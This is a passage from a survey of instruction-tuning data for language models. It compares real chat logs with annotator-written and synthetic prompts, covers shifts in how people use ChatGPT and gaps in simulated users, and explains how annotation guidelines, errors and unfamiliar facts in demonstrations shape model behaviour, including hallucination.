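Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023), a different group from the InstructGPT team, used ShareGPT in *The Shifted and The Overlooked* to find tasks that researchers were neglecting. They had GPT-4 label 94,145 samples by naming the subject, summarising the request in a sentence and then naming the task. GPT-4 could invent its own labels and produced 13,783 task types. Many were near-duplicates, such as "recipe suggestions" and "cooking tips", which the researchers merged using word rules, similarity scores and manual checks. Three graduate students checked 100 labels and found none entirely wrong, though some were only partly correct.

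For comparison, the researchers sorted 2,911 English datasets from Hugging Face by task. More than two thirds were for question answering or text classification, and over 80% took their text from Wikipedia or the news. Almost all the ShareGPT requests called for free-form text. Help with writing made up 21.3% of them and help with code 19.9%. The requests also included six less common tasks that academic work had rarely covered in the form users wanted.

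| Task | Share of ShareGPT samples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 7.3% | How a Robert Frost poem uses metaphor |
| Evaluation | 4% | Scoring a CV against a list of rules |
| Discussion | 3.8% | Whether to give to local or overseas charities |
| Advice | 3% | Whether to worry about a hostile father |
| Planning | 2.7% | A drive from London to Nice in an electric car |
| Design | 2.5% | Logo ideas for a start-up |

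Together these make up about 23% of the samples. Some of the tasks were old research topics in a different form. Computer scientists have worked on planning since the 1960s, but the planning tests of 2023 mostly involved simple actions such as stacking blocks. The driver on the way to Nice had to plan around fixed dates, a limit of five hours' driving a day and a battery that needed charging.

These figures compare users with academic datasets, not with annotators' demonstrations. OpenAI's annotators could make up any task, and Dolly's writers were free to ask for advice or a travel plan. Finding out whether they did would require labeling their prompts in the same way. The comparison also counts each academic dataset once, whether it has hundreds of examples or millions, so it describes what researchers built more than the mix of examples a model would train on if all the datasets were combined.

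The proportions in ShareGPT are also only a rough guide to what users ask for. People chose what to upload, and they are more likely to share a clever program or a funny story than a reworded email. The 94,145 samples came from about 51,000 conversations, which were split because they were too long for the software, so a long coding session could count several times.

### WildChat beside the annotators' datasets

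Zhao and colleagues compared WildChat with other datasets, including LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations from a site where people try out and rate different chatbots.

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Mean turns | Mean prompt length (tokens) | Languages | User turns flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A model | 1.0 | 20 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Dolly | Company staff | 1.0 | 110 | 1 | 0.00% |
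| Open Assistant | Volunteers | 2.3 | 33 | 11 | 0.53% |
| ShareGPT | Users who shared chats | 3.5 | 94 | 41 | 0.16% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Users of a rating site | 2.0 | 70 | 65 | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Users of free chatbots | 2.5 | 296 | 68 | 6.05% |

WildChat's prompts are on average about nine times as long as Open Assistant's and fifteen times as long as Alpaca's. But real users don't always write longer prompts than annotators. Prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, also from real users, are shorter than Dolly's, and in OpenAI's data the annotators' prompts were longer than the users'. WildChat's standard deviation is about 1,600 tokens, so its average depends heavily on a minority of very long messages, which are probably pasted documents and programs.

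The spread of prompt lengths is more informative than the average. Alpaca's standard deviation is only 15 tokens, so the model that generated its prompts wrote almost only short requests. Such a dataset leaves out users who paste in a contract and ask about one clause. Alpaca and Dolly also contain no follow-up messages, while about 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn. A model trained only on Alpaca or Dolly would therefore get no demonstrations of how to respond when a user says that the first answer missed the point.

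Each language's share of a dataset is a fairer comparison than the number of languages, because a dataset of a million conversations will contain more rare languages than one of 46,000. Open Assistant's volunteers wrote about the same share of non-English text as WildChat's users, but in a different mix of languages. English makes up 56% of turns in Open Assistant and 53% in WildChat, while Spanish accounts for 17.6% and 2.7%, and Chinese for 4.1% and 13.4%. English makes up 92% of ShareGPT and 78% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, so real users also differ greatly from one service to another.

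The clearest difference is in unsafe requests. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 6% of user turns in WildChat, mostly for sexual content, and practically none in Dolly or Alpaca. This gap could arise without anyone planning it, because few employees would write such requests for their employer. A developer may not want a model to fulfil these requests, but the model still has to respond to them. ShareGPT's users were talking to a similar chatbot, but the flagged rate in the conversations they published was less than a thirtieth of WildChat's, which shows how selectively they published. The exact rates are uncertain, since a second tool flagged 8% of WildChat's user turns and fewer than 4% were flagged by both.

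To compare diversity, Zhao and colleagues took 10,000 opening prompts from each dataset and plotted them on a two-dimensional map, with similar prompts close together. WildChat's points overlapped almost perfectly with those of every other dataset and also covered areas where the others had none. The samples were equal in size, so WildChat's million conversations gave it no advantage. However, such maps distort distances and densities, and they don't show what proportion of use lies in the extra areas.

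### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Zhao and colleagues also measured overlap without sorting prompts into types. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 7B on the opening prompts of each dataset, without any answers, and measured how well it predicted the prompts in the others. For a model trained on dataset $A$ and tested on dataset $B$, the measure is essentially the SFT loss, computed on the prompts in $B$ instead of on answers. If the prompts in $B$ resemble many of those in $A$, the model should assign them fairly high probability, and the loss should be low.

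The two directions can give very different results, because a model trained on a broad dataset predicts a narrow one better than the reverse. Suppose half the prompts in $A$ ask for poems and half ask about spreadsheets, while all the prompts in $B$ ask for poems. Counting only the type of request, a model trained on $A$ gives poems a probability of one half, so its loss on $B$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.7, higher than that of a model trained on $B$. If the model trained on $B$ gives spreadsheet questions a probability of 1 in 1,000, its loss on $A$ is about 2.8 higher than that of a model trained on $A$.

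The model trained on WildChat had the lowest loss on Open Assistant and ShareGPT, apart from the models trained on those datasets, and came close to the best on Alpaca and Dolly. Annotators' prompts therefore have something in common with real use, since a model trained on a large chat log can predict them fairly well. But this result gives little evidence about coverage gaps, which would show up when a model trained on Dolly or Alpaca is tested on WildChat. Zhao and colleagues discuss only the model trained on WildChat.

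The test has other limits. Each model was trained on 70% of its dataset, so the WildChat model probably saw many times more prompts than the Dolly model, and some of its advantage may come from quantity. The loss depends on spelling, punctuation and language as well as on what people want. It is also an average, so a kind of request that makes up 1% of a dataset gets only about 1% of the weight, even if the model has never seen anything like it.

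For a more practical comparison, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on complete WildChat conversations, with the same settings that another team had used to train Vicuna on ShareGPT. GPT-4 graded both models on a set of test conversations, giving the WildChat model 6.35 out of 10 and Vicuna 6.13. The unfiltered log was thus at least as useful as conversations people had selected, though the difference is small.

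### How use has moved since the early logs

ShareGPT and most of WildChat date from 2023 and early 2024, when chatbots had far fewer users. The best evidence on later use comes from OpenAI's own records. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million consumer ChatGPT conversations and had a model classify one message from each, so that no researcher read the messages. By July 2025 the service had about 700 million weekly users, and the mix of topics had changed considerably in a year.

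| Topic | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas) | about 29% | about 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | just over 7% |

Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. The number of work messages more than tripled, but the number of other messages grew eightfold. New users explain only part of this shift. Chatterji and colleagues found that early users also moved towards non-work use, at almost the same rate as everyone else. Prompt shift can therefore occur even if a service keeps the same users. A developer whose training set matched the mix of July 2024 would, a year later, need to weight information requests by about 1.7 and technical requests by about 0.4 to match the new mix.

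Computer programming made up only 4.2% of messages, compared with the 19.9% for coding help in ShareGPT. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that much of the programming use moved to coding tools that connect to the models directly, which their sample excludes. They also cite a finding that a third of work-related conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, concerned programming. A training set that matched consumer ChatGPT use would therefore contain too little programming for a coding tool.

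The study also left out business accounts, logged-out users, people who had opted out of sharing data for training and users who gave their age as under 18. Its sample is still much closer to random than ShareGPT's or WildChat's.

OpenAI's global figures are a useful check on WildChat. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) applied OpenAI's categories to 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australian addresses between April 2023 and July 2025. They classed 61.1% as work-related, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's global figures. Requests for the model to produce something, such as a draft or a program, made up 74.8%, compared with 39.8% globally, and requests for information or advice 13.9%, compared with 42.1%.

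Ma and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how Australians use ChatGPT, but warn that the comparison is not controlled. A simpler explanation is that WildChat attracts people who want help with work. In their samples from four other countries, the work-related share was 40.9% for the United Kingdom, 51.0% for the United States, 53.0% for Canada and 83.8% for China, all above OpenAI's global figure. Their definition of work also included academic activity, which may have raised the numbers. In the Australian conversations, Persian was the second most common language, at 11.3%, and chat, role play and personal matters rose from under 10% of conversations for most of 2024 to 60% in June 2025. A few heavy users could easily produce such figures.

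One finding does depend on location. About 3.4% of the conversations explicitly concerned Australian matters, such as a warranty dispute under Australian consumer law or a question about the tax office. An annotator in Manila or Dhaka would be unlikely to invent such a request and might not know how to answer one correctly.

Use seems to have continued to broaden. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that individual users took up a wider range of topics over time, including more questions about health and mental health. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growth across age groups and in more countries. The exact share of personal conversation is uncertain, however, because classifiers can mislabel conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) found that only 35% of the conversations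 a classifier marked as expressing something, rather than asking for something, were marked correctly.

### Synthetic prompts grown from real ones

Chat logs go out of date, contain private information and are hard for most developers to get. These problems would matter little if models could write the prompts that users would have written. Alpaca's short, uniform prompts suggest that a model cannot do this from a few seed examples, so later projects started from much larger collections of real queries.

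*FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) turned about 18 million queries into templates by replacing the specific parts with blanks. One template is a request for free apps that convert one file format to another, with both formats left blank. Software then matched each template to web documents that could fill the blanks and contained an answer. A model wrote out the prompt and built the answer, at least 80% of which had to come directly from the document. A second model discarded weak results. One run produced about 1.08 billion prompts with answers, and no template accounted for more than 0.09% of them.

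The templates came from real people, most of whom were not talking to a chatbot. About half of the final prompts came from GooAQ, a collection of search-engine questions, and 27% came from Reddit. The chatbot datasets LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat supplied about 9% and 6%. Requiring a document that contains the answer also favours factual questions. By contrast, in two thirds of ChatGPT writing requests, users ask the model to change text they have supplied, and no web page contains the revised text.

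Only 4.3 million of the 18 million templates appeared in that run, and Patel and colleagues report that complex templates were hard to fill. They estimate that ten times as many documents would bring in only about 1.7 times as many templates.

The prompts worked well as training data. Patel and colleagues trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on equal amounts of text. The model trained on FineInstructions scored 33.0% on a mixed set of academic questions, compared with 24.0% for one trained on the original documents and 27.1% for the best of the other synthetic methods. The researchers did not compare the synthetic prompts with the real queries behind them.

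Zhu and colleagues aimed for harder prompts. They gathered 1.92 million conversations from seven public datasets, including Dolly, Open Assistant, ShareGPT and WildChat, and removed incomplete, non-English and repetitive ones, which left 690,000. A model then scored each opening prompt against seven criteria, such as whether it was specific and required problem-solving, and they kept the 29,000 with full marks. These served as examples for a model that wrote new prompts from web documents. Given a document, it described someone who might be reading it and a reason that person might ask something, then wrote the request. The resulting million prompts are called SynthQuestions.

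A Llama 3 8B model trained on SynthQuestions won 19.2% of comparisons against a GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a model as judge. Models trained on two other large synthetic sets won about 6% and 7%. With 100,000 prompts, the win rate was 15.6% when the prompts were grounded in documents and imagined people, and less than 11% when a model simply wrote new prompts from the real examples.

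SynthQuestions is not a sample of what users ask, and was not meant to be one. Removing repetition discards information about which requests are common. The difficulty filter keeps about 4% of what remains, and vague prompts score badly even though real users send many of them.

In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of real and synthetic prompts. They selected 4,000 good WildChat prompts and gave a model two at a time, instructing it to plan and then write a new prompt with similar features. They then used either real or synthetic prompts for preference training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 5,000 pairs of answers in each case. Averaged over two benchmarks, the trained model scored 46.8 with unfiltered WildChat prompts, 50.7 with filtered WildChat prompts and 54.7 with filtered synthetic ones. With ordinary Self-Instruct prompts, it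 scored 47.4, about the same as with unfiltered WildChat prompts.

Synthetic prompts can therefore be better training material than the real prompts they were based on, at least for preference training. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of filtering to noise in the human prompts. Some of that noise is useless, but some consists of half-explained requests that a deployed model will have to handle. Both benchmarks use selected prompts and a model as judge, so a high score doesn't show that the model has become better at handling other prompts, or that the synthetic prompts resemble what users send.

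### How far simulated users depart from real ones

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested that resemblance directly in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. A user simulator is a model that plays the user in a conversation with an assistant, so that developers can train or test the assistant without people. They tested 24 simulators on coding and writing, using 5,000 English WildChat conversations for each. A model extracted the real user's goal from the original conversation, and the simulator then pursued that goal with an assistant.

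A model then described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background, reacted to answers and phrased things. Mehri and colleagues sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. Let $P(c)$ be the share of real users in cluster $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated ones, and let $M$ be the average of the two. Their main measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

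$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

The measure is zero if simulated users fall into each cluster as often as real users do. It rises when simulators miss things that real users do or do things that real users don't. Two groups of real users with similar goals also differ a little by chance, so Mehri and colleagues measured that difference as a baseline.

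| Users compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b (trained to imitate users) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B (the furthest from real users) | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Even the best simulator's divergence was almost nine times the baseline for coding and about twenty times for writing. UserLM-8b had the best writing score, but its training data included WildChat and overlapped with the test data. A simple classifier could tell real from simulated users with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator. Larger models were not reliably better.

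When Gemini 3.1 Pro played a user on coding tasks, its differences from real users were easy to recognise. It asked for alternatives and rejected bad solutions much as people do, but it rarely gave the terse, businesslike orders that real users give, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that they seldom include. Training a model to be a good assistant may make it worse at playing a user. In a preliminary experiment on writing, the base version of one small Qwen model imitated real users more closely than the assistant-trained version did.

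A developer could easily miss these differences. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text of the conversations instead of the descriptions of behaviour, every simulator looked close to real users, because both discussed the same subjects. Using several simulators helps only a little, since many behave alike. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the coding divergence from 0.246 to 0.226.

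The true gap may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because the real users were talking to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, while the simulated ones talked to a much newer Qwen model. Real users might also complain and explain less to a better assistant. The baseline doesn't account for this because both of its groups used the older models.

The test made the simulators' task easier by giving each one a real person's goal, so they did not have to decide what to ask for. The figures therefore measure only how a simulated user pursues a request. A developer looking for requests missing from the training data would still have to get the goals from real users.

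## 2023–2025: what annotators' answers teach besides the task

Even when annotators work on real prompts, their answers may not be what users need. Suppose a user who only wants a missing comma added types "fix this pls" above a three-line email. The annotator can't ask whether this means correcting the email or rewriting it, so they have to guess. Following guidelines to write polished, complete answers, they rewrite the email and explain each change. If they have only a few minutes and the email concerns a lease, they may not notice that a smoother sentence now means something different. Or they may paste everything into a chatbot and submit the result.

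If the guidelines let annotators skip unclear prompts, as OpenAI's did, this prompt gets no answer. The model then has no demonstration of asking what the user wants, which may be the best response.

### How guidelines shape prompts and answers

*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which volunteers wrote and edited 204,114 prompts with answers in 65 languages. The guidelines required both prompts and answers to be free of spelling and grammar mistakes and written in coherent full sentences of reasonable length. Prompts also had to state the task clearly.

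Many real prompts, including the messier ones from OpenAI's customers, would fail these rules, so an Aya volunteer would have had to rewrite them or leave them out. The resulting training data should contain few examples of how to answer someone who types carelessly. This may do limited harm, since pretraining data includes plenty of untidy text. But applying the rules to prompts has little benefit, because the model learns to imitate only the answers. A developer could require tidy answers and leave the prompts as users wrote them.

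The guidelines also encouraged volunteers to add detail and context, because many existing answers were a single word. As a result, edited answers were on average 25% longer than the originals. One Portuguese question asks for the capital of the Brazilian state of Bahia. The answer names Salvador, then gives its founding date, its past as Brazil's first capital and the attractions of its historic centre. The extra detail suits a curious reader, but someone filling in a form needs only the city's name.

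Halfway through the project, the organisers introduced a score that rewarded edits and good ratings from other volunteers, and new answers became markedly longer. Volunteers also approved longer examples more often, with a correlation of 0.27. Singh and colleagues conclude that long prompts and answers matter for a good experience with the model. However, the volunteers who approved examples were following the same guidelines, so their ratings are weak evidence of what users prefer.

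In some languages, one person's habits could shape most of the data. In 12 languages, the five most active volunteers supplied every example, and a single volunteer supplied all the Zulu examples. One person's misunderstanding can therefore affect many examples. One contributor, with 3,684 submissions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic, used extracts of text as prompts and their continuations as answers. Such examples teach a model to continue text, the behaviour SFT is meant to replace.

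Aya's organisers gave volunteers existing examples to edit, partly to show them the expected format. Such examples help newcomers but can also narrow what they write. In 2022, Parmar and colleagues found that crowd workers writing items for language-understanding tests reproduced patterns from the examples in their instructions.

### Errors in the answers

*DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023) found clear errors in all three instruction datasets it examined: the data behind T0, a similar collection called Super-NaturalInstructions, and Alpaca. People had converted the first two from academic datasets and a model had written Alpaca, so the results are weak evidence of how often annotators make mistakes when answering users' prompts.

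The researchers examined 300 Alpaca examples that volunteers had changed or removed in a cleaned version, comparing each with a similar example from that version. They agreed that 146 examples were faulty. More than half of these contained stray text, such as "No input required", and 14 had problems with facts or arithmetic. One answer gives the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 as 6.4, when it is 6.8.

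Some answers rely on information that nobody supplied. One prompt asks for a tweet summarising an article about an animal rescue in Thailand, but has only the words "The article" where the text should be. The annotator wrote that rescuers had freed 63 bears. Weber-Genzel and colleagues argue that a model should ask for missing material, but training on this answer would teach it to make the material up.

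Errors in training data do not always carry over into the trained model. In a preliminary experiment, Weber-Genzel and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 examples, roughly 8% of them faulty, and another on a corrected version. On held-out tasks, the models scored 35.7 and 35.9, respectively, on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answers. The model trained on the faulty data also correctly answered some questions that had wrong answers in its training data. But a different model, T0, did learn an error. In its training data, one template for asking whether two questions mean the same thing always had an empty answer, and T0 always gave an empty response to that template.

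These results are compatible, because the held-out tasks would not reveal damage confined to the faulty tasks. They suggest that an error does most harm when it appears in every example of a recognisable kind of prompt. Guidelines produce this consistency. If every annotator answers short questions with a paragraph, the training data contains no short answers to counter the habit.

### Answers copied from a chatbot

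Annotators paid by the task can earn more by letting a chatbot write their answers. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) reran a summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They used workers' keystrokes and a classifier that detects model-written text to estimate that 33–46% of workers had used a language model.

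This figure dates from ChatGPT's first year. It comes from a task that chatbots did well, and Veselovsky and colleagues caution that it may not apply to other tasks. Chatbots can now do many more annotation tasks, so annotators are probably more tempted to use them. Aya's guidelines prohibited model-written text in original contributions, but such a rule works only if contributors obey it or organisers can detect violations.

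When an annotator copies from a chatbot, the model learns the chatbot's guess about what the user meant, along with its usual length, layout and mistakes. The dataset may still be labeled as human-written. If the chatbot is larger than the model being trained, its answers may also contain many facts that the smaller model lacks.

### When the annotator knows more than the model

A correct answer can also be a bad demonstration. Suppose an annotator looks up the location of a small town that the base model has no information about. The model can reduce its loss by memorising the location or by becoming more likely to produce a confident place name after any such question. The second change would lead it to invent locations for other towns it knows nothing about. Researchers call such false statements hallucinations.

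Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether new facts in SFT have this kind of effect in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used a Google base model, PaLM 2-S, and short factual questions such as "Who founded Science of Mind?" To find which facts the model already knew, they collected 170 answers to each question, using ten sets of worked examples, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of different kinds of fact and tested them on questions outside the training data.

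| Facts in the training data | Test accuracy, best stopping point | Test accuracy, 50 passes | Accuracy on well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known to the base model | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Known less reliably | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

The last column covers only facts the base model got right with all ten sets of examples. After long training on unknown facts, the model got almost half of them wrong. Training on facts it already knew did almost no damage, and the ones it knew less reliably gave the best overall results.

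The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point, after 5–10 passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. The harm came with longer training. OpenAI trained its SFT baseline for 16 passes through the demonstrations, so long training does occur in practice, although pass counts aren't directly comparable across datasets and training settings.

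Changing the answers to unknown questions to "I don't know" also helped. When trained on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, the model had answered every test question and got 43.0% right at the best stopping point. After the change, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, or about 36% of all the questions. It made far fewer errors but also withheld some correct answers.

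Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on short questions. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) studied longer answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples with long, expert answers from online forums. The model often began correctly and then invented material, apparently to reach the length it had learned to imitate. When they used GPT-4 to shorten the training answers, the model trained on the shorter versions gave answers with less depth, but they were more factual and helpful.

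Ghosh and colleagues also traced where the invented material came from. Experts examined 1,000 false or unhelpful phrases from models trained on LIMA or Dolly, and linked 87% of them to training examples about similar concepts. For instance, a model asked about the largest and shortest English words borrowed material from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. For models trained with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones, the experts linked 13.9% of 500 phrases. These links relied on the experts' judgment, and a determined reader can find some link to a dataset of 15,000 examples, but this wouldn't easily explain why the figure was so much lower with LoRA.

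### Forgetting old facts and guessing at missing ones

Later work examined why new facts do so much damage. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. They first taught a model some of these facts through further pretraining, to control which ones it already had. When all the SFT examples about one attribute were new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. A few unfamiliar examples did more damage when they made up all the examples of their kind than when the same number were mixed with familiar ones.

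Specialist demonstrations may be especially harmful when, for example, a doctor's answers are the only examples about a rare disease and contain nothing the base model has already learned. Dang and colleagues found that adding a few facts the model had already learned near the end of training greatly reduced the problem.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original effect with other models but found a different main cause. New facts seem to interfere with stored facts about similar things, so that learning about a fictional city called Bergadena leads to errors about Milan. The researchers taught models invented facts about either realistic names, such as Bergadena, or random identifiers. Realistic names caused more forgetting as the number of facts grew, while random identifiers caused almost none, even with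 a million facts. If the models were only learning the habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of names should have caused similar damage.

Penalising the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself cut the loss of accuracy on known facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, while the model still learned new facts. The effect was smaller with ordinary instruction data. After standard SFT on 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on known facts was 2.6 points below the base model's, while with the penalty it was 3.1 points above.

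But Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. Their result explains why models forget, but leaves open whether demonstrations also teach them to guess on questions they could never answer.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, come closer to that question, using answers that volunteers wrote for Open Assistant. They split 3,468 answers into separate claims and asked the base model, Qwen3-4B, several questions about each factual claim. It could consistently recall 79.4% of them. The researchers had another model rewrite the answers without the factual claims it could not consistently recall, or replace an answer with a refusal if too little was left. They also tried a milder filter from earlier work, which removes claims that the base model assigns a low probability. They then asked each trained model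 for 500 biographies.

| Training answers | Claims supported by evidence | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| As volunteers wrote them | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Without low-probability claims | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Without claims the model could not recall | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

With the stricter method, the model was much more reliable when it answered, but it refused half the requests and produced about half as many correct claims. Almost all the refusals were about people for whom the ordinary model invented facts, so most seem justified. The milder filter improved accuracy without making the model less informative. Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims in otherwise identical training data, and report that this changed how much the model invented.

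An answer's value as a demonstration therefore depends partly on the model that will imitate it. The same paragraph by a knowledgeable annotator might suit a large model but teach a small one to make up facts.

### Asking models to break conventions

Guidelines also teach conventions that some users don't want. For *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) drew on their experience of SFT annotation to list conventions that annotators usually follow, then wrote instructions that go against them. The name refers to IFEval, an earlier test that uses instructions a program can check for compliance. The new test has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Models grade the answers, and their grades matched those of human experts 98% of the time.

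The table gives English scores out of 100 for OpenAI's o3, which did best of the mid-2025 models tested, and for two versions of Qwen3-235B. The "Thinking" version writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Instruction type | What the prompt asks for | o3 | Qwen3 Thinking | Qwen3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | An answer to a flawed question, such as one with no correct option | 56.7 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
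| Intentional textual flaws | A set number of typos | 88.4 | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Code without comments | Working code with no explanations | 82.9 | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Advice with no lists or paragraph breaks | 68.4 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | Exactly five right answers to ten easy questions | 78.9 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
| Instructional induction | An answer to an easy question disguised as a familiar puzzle | 70.6 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
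| Mid-turn modification | Obedience to the last of several changing instructions | 84.6 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Counterfactual answering | An answer based only on a text that contains a falsehood | 82.1 | 68.5 | 51.9 |
| Overall | | 75.7 | 54.2 | 40.3 |

In one question-correction prompt, a full cup of water weighs 150 grams, and 100 grams after someone pours out two thirds of the water. The prompt asks for the weight of the empty cup and offers 25, 35, 45 or 55 grams. Claude 4 Opus worked out the correct answer, 75 grams, noted that it was not an option, and chose 45 as a "reasonable middle value".

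Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to SFT, because its datasets rarely contain flawed questions or requests for bad spelling. This is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate demonstrations as the cause, because it includes no base models and doesn't compare models that differ only in their demonstrations. Preference training could produce the same habits, and so could pretraining, since most exam questions in ordinary text have a correct option.

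The scores also don't fully fit the explanation. The researchers say annotators enforce conventions such as commenting code, yet even the weaker Qwen3 model usually left comments out when asked. Reasoning before answering improved Qwen3's overall score, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that reasoning helps models override their training. But on flawed questions, the Thinking version did far worse than the Instruct version.

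Other failures look like ordinary difficulty. One prompt asked for three sentences with one, two and three typos. Claude 4 Opus readily misspelled words but put the wrong number of typos in each sentence, so the problem was counting rather than a reluctance to make mistakes. With the best of 32 answers to each question, four of five models scored close to or above 90. The models can therefore usually produce what the prompt asks for. This would be expected if a learned preference were getting in the way, but any unreliable skill would also improve with 32 attempts.

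A direct test would fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same prompts, the first with answers that always follow a convention such as using lists, and the second with answers that only sometimes do. If only the first copy had difficulty avoiding lists on request, the demonstrations would be the cause.

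## 2023–2026: how models handle requests missing from the training data

No set of demonstrations covers every kind of request, so developers need to know what a model does when a user asks for something new. Some researchers think a base model can already do most of what users want and that a few demonstrations are enough to make it respond like an assistant, in which case coverage gaps matter little. Others have found that models handle new instructions only after training on a wide enough variety of instructions. If that holds generally, narrow training data could cause failures on almost any unfamiliar request.

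### A thousand careful examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference training.

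The researchers wanted answers in a uniform style and prompts as varied as possible. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing. They wrote another 200 themselves and took 50 from an academic collection, each from a different task.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models of spring 2023 on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46% and Google Bard's in 58%. The figure was 65% against OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had gone through preference training. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

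Zhou and colleagues also tested LIMA on 20 prompts unlike anything in its training data, such as a request for a stand-up routine about an electricity company. They rated nine answers excellent and seven acceptable, and four failed. In a random sample of 50 prompts, most of which had a related training example, six answers failed. They concluded that LIMA did about as well on new kinds of request as on familiar ones. But with only 20 prompts, the true failure rate on new kinds of request could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The test prompts were also not entirely independent of the training prompts, because members of the research team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts after a good deal of contact with the colleagues who wrote training prompts.

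LIMA's training data had no multi-turn conversations, and when the researchers held ten conversations with the model, 15 of its 42 answers failed. After they added 30 conversations to the training data and retrained the model, only 1 of 46 answers failed, and the share they rated excellent rose from 45% to 76%. In early experiments, the model also struggled when a prompt specified the structure of the answer, such as a summary in bullet points. Adding six training examples with such requirements greatly improved its answers to these prompts. The model could then write a marketing plan with five required sections, though it had never trained on a marketing plan.

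These results support the superficial alignment hypothesis, because thirty conversations are too few to teach a model to converse from nothing. The gap would still have affected users, since the first version failed in about a third of its answers. The base model's existing abilities meant that a few examples could fill the gap, but only after someone noticed it.

Zhou and colleagues also thought variety mattered. Using a smaller model and ChatGPT as the grader, they found that training on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples brought no improvement. Yet 2,000 Stack Exchange examples worked better than 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The researchers acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways, but the result suggests that more examples help only if they add something new.

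### Following instructions without training on them

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) make an even stronger case for the base model's abilities. They trained two base models on LIMA's answers with the prompts deleted. Because the data didn't show which answer belonged to which prompt, it should teach only what answers look like. They also trained on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem for a given title.

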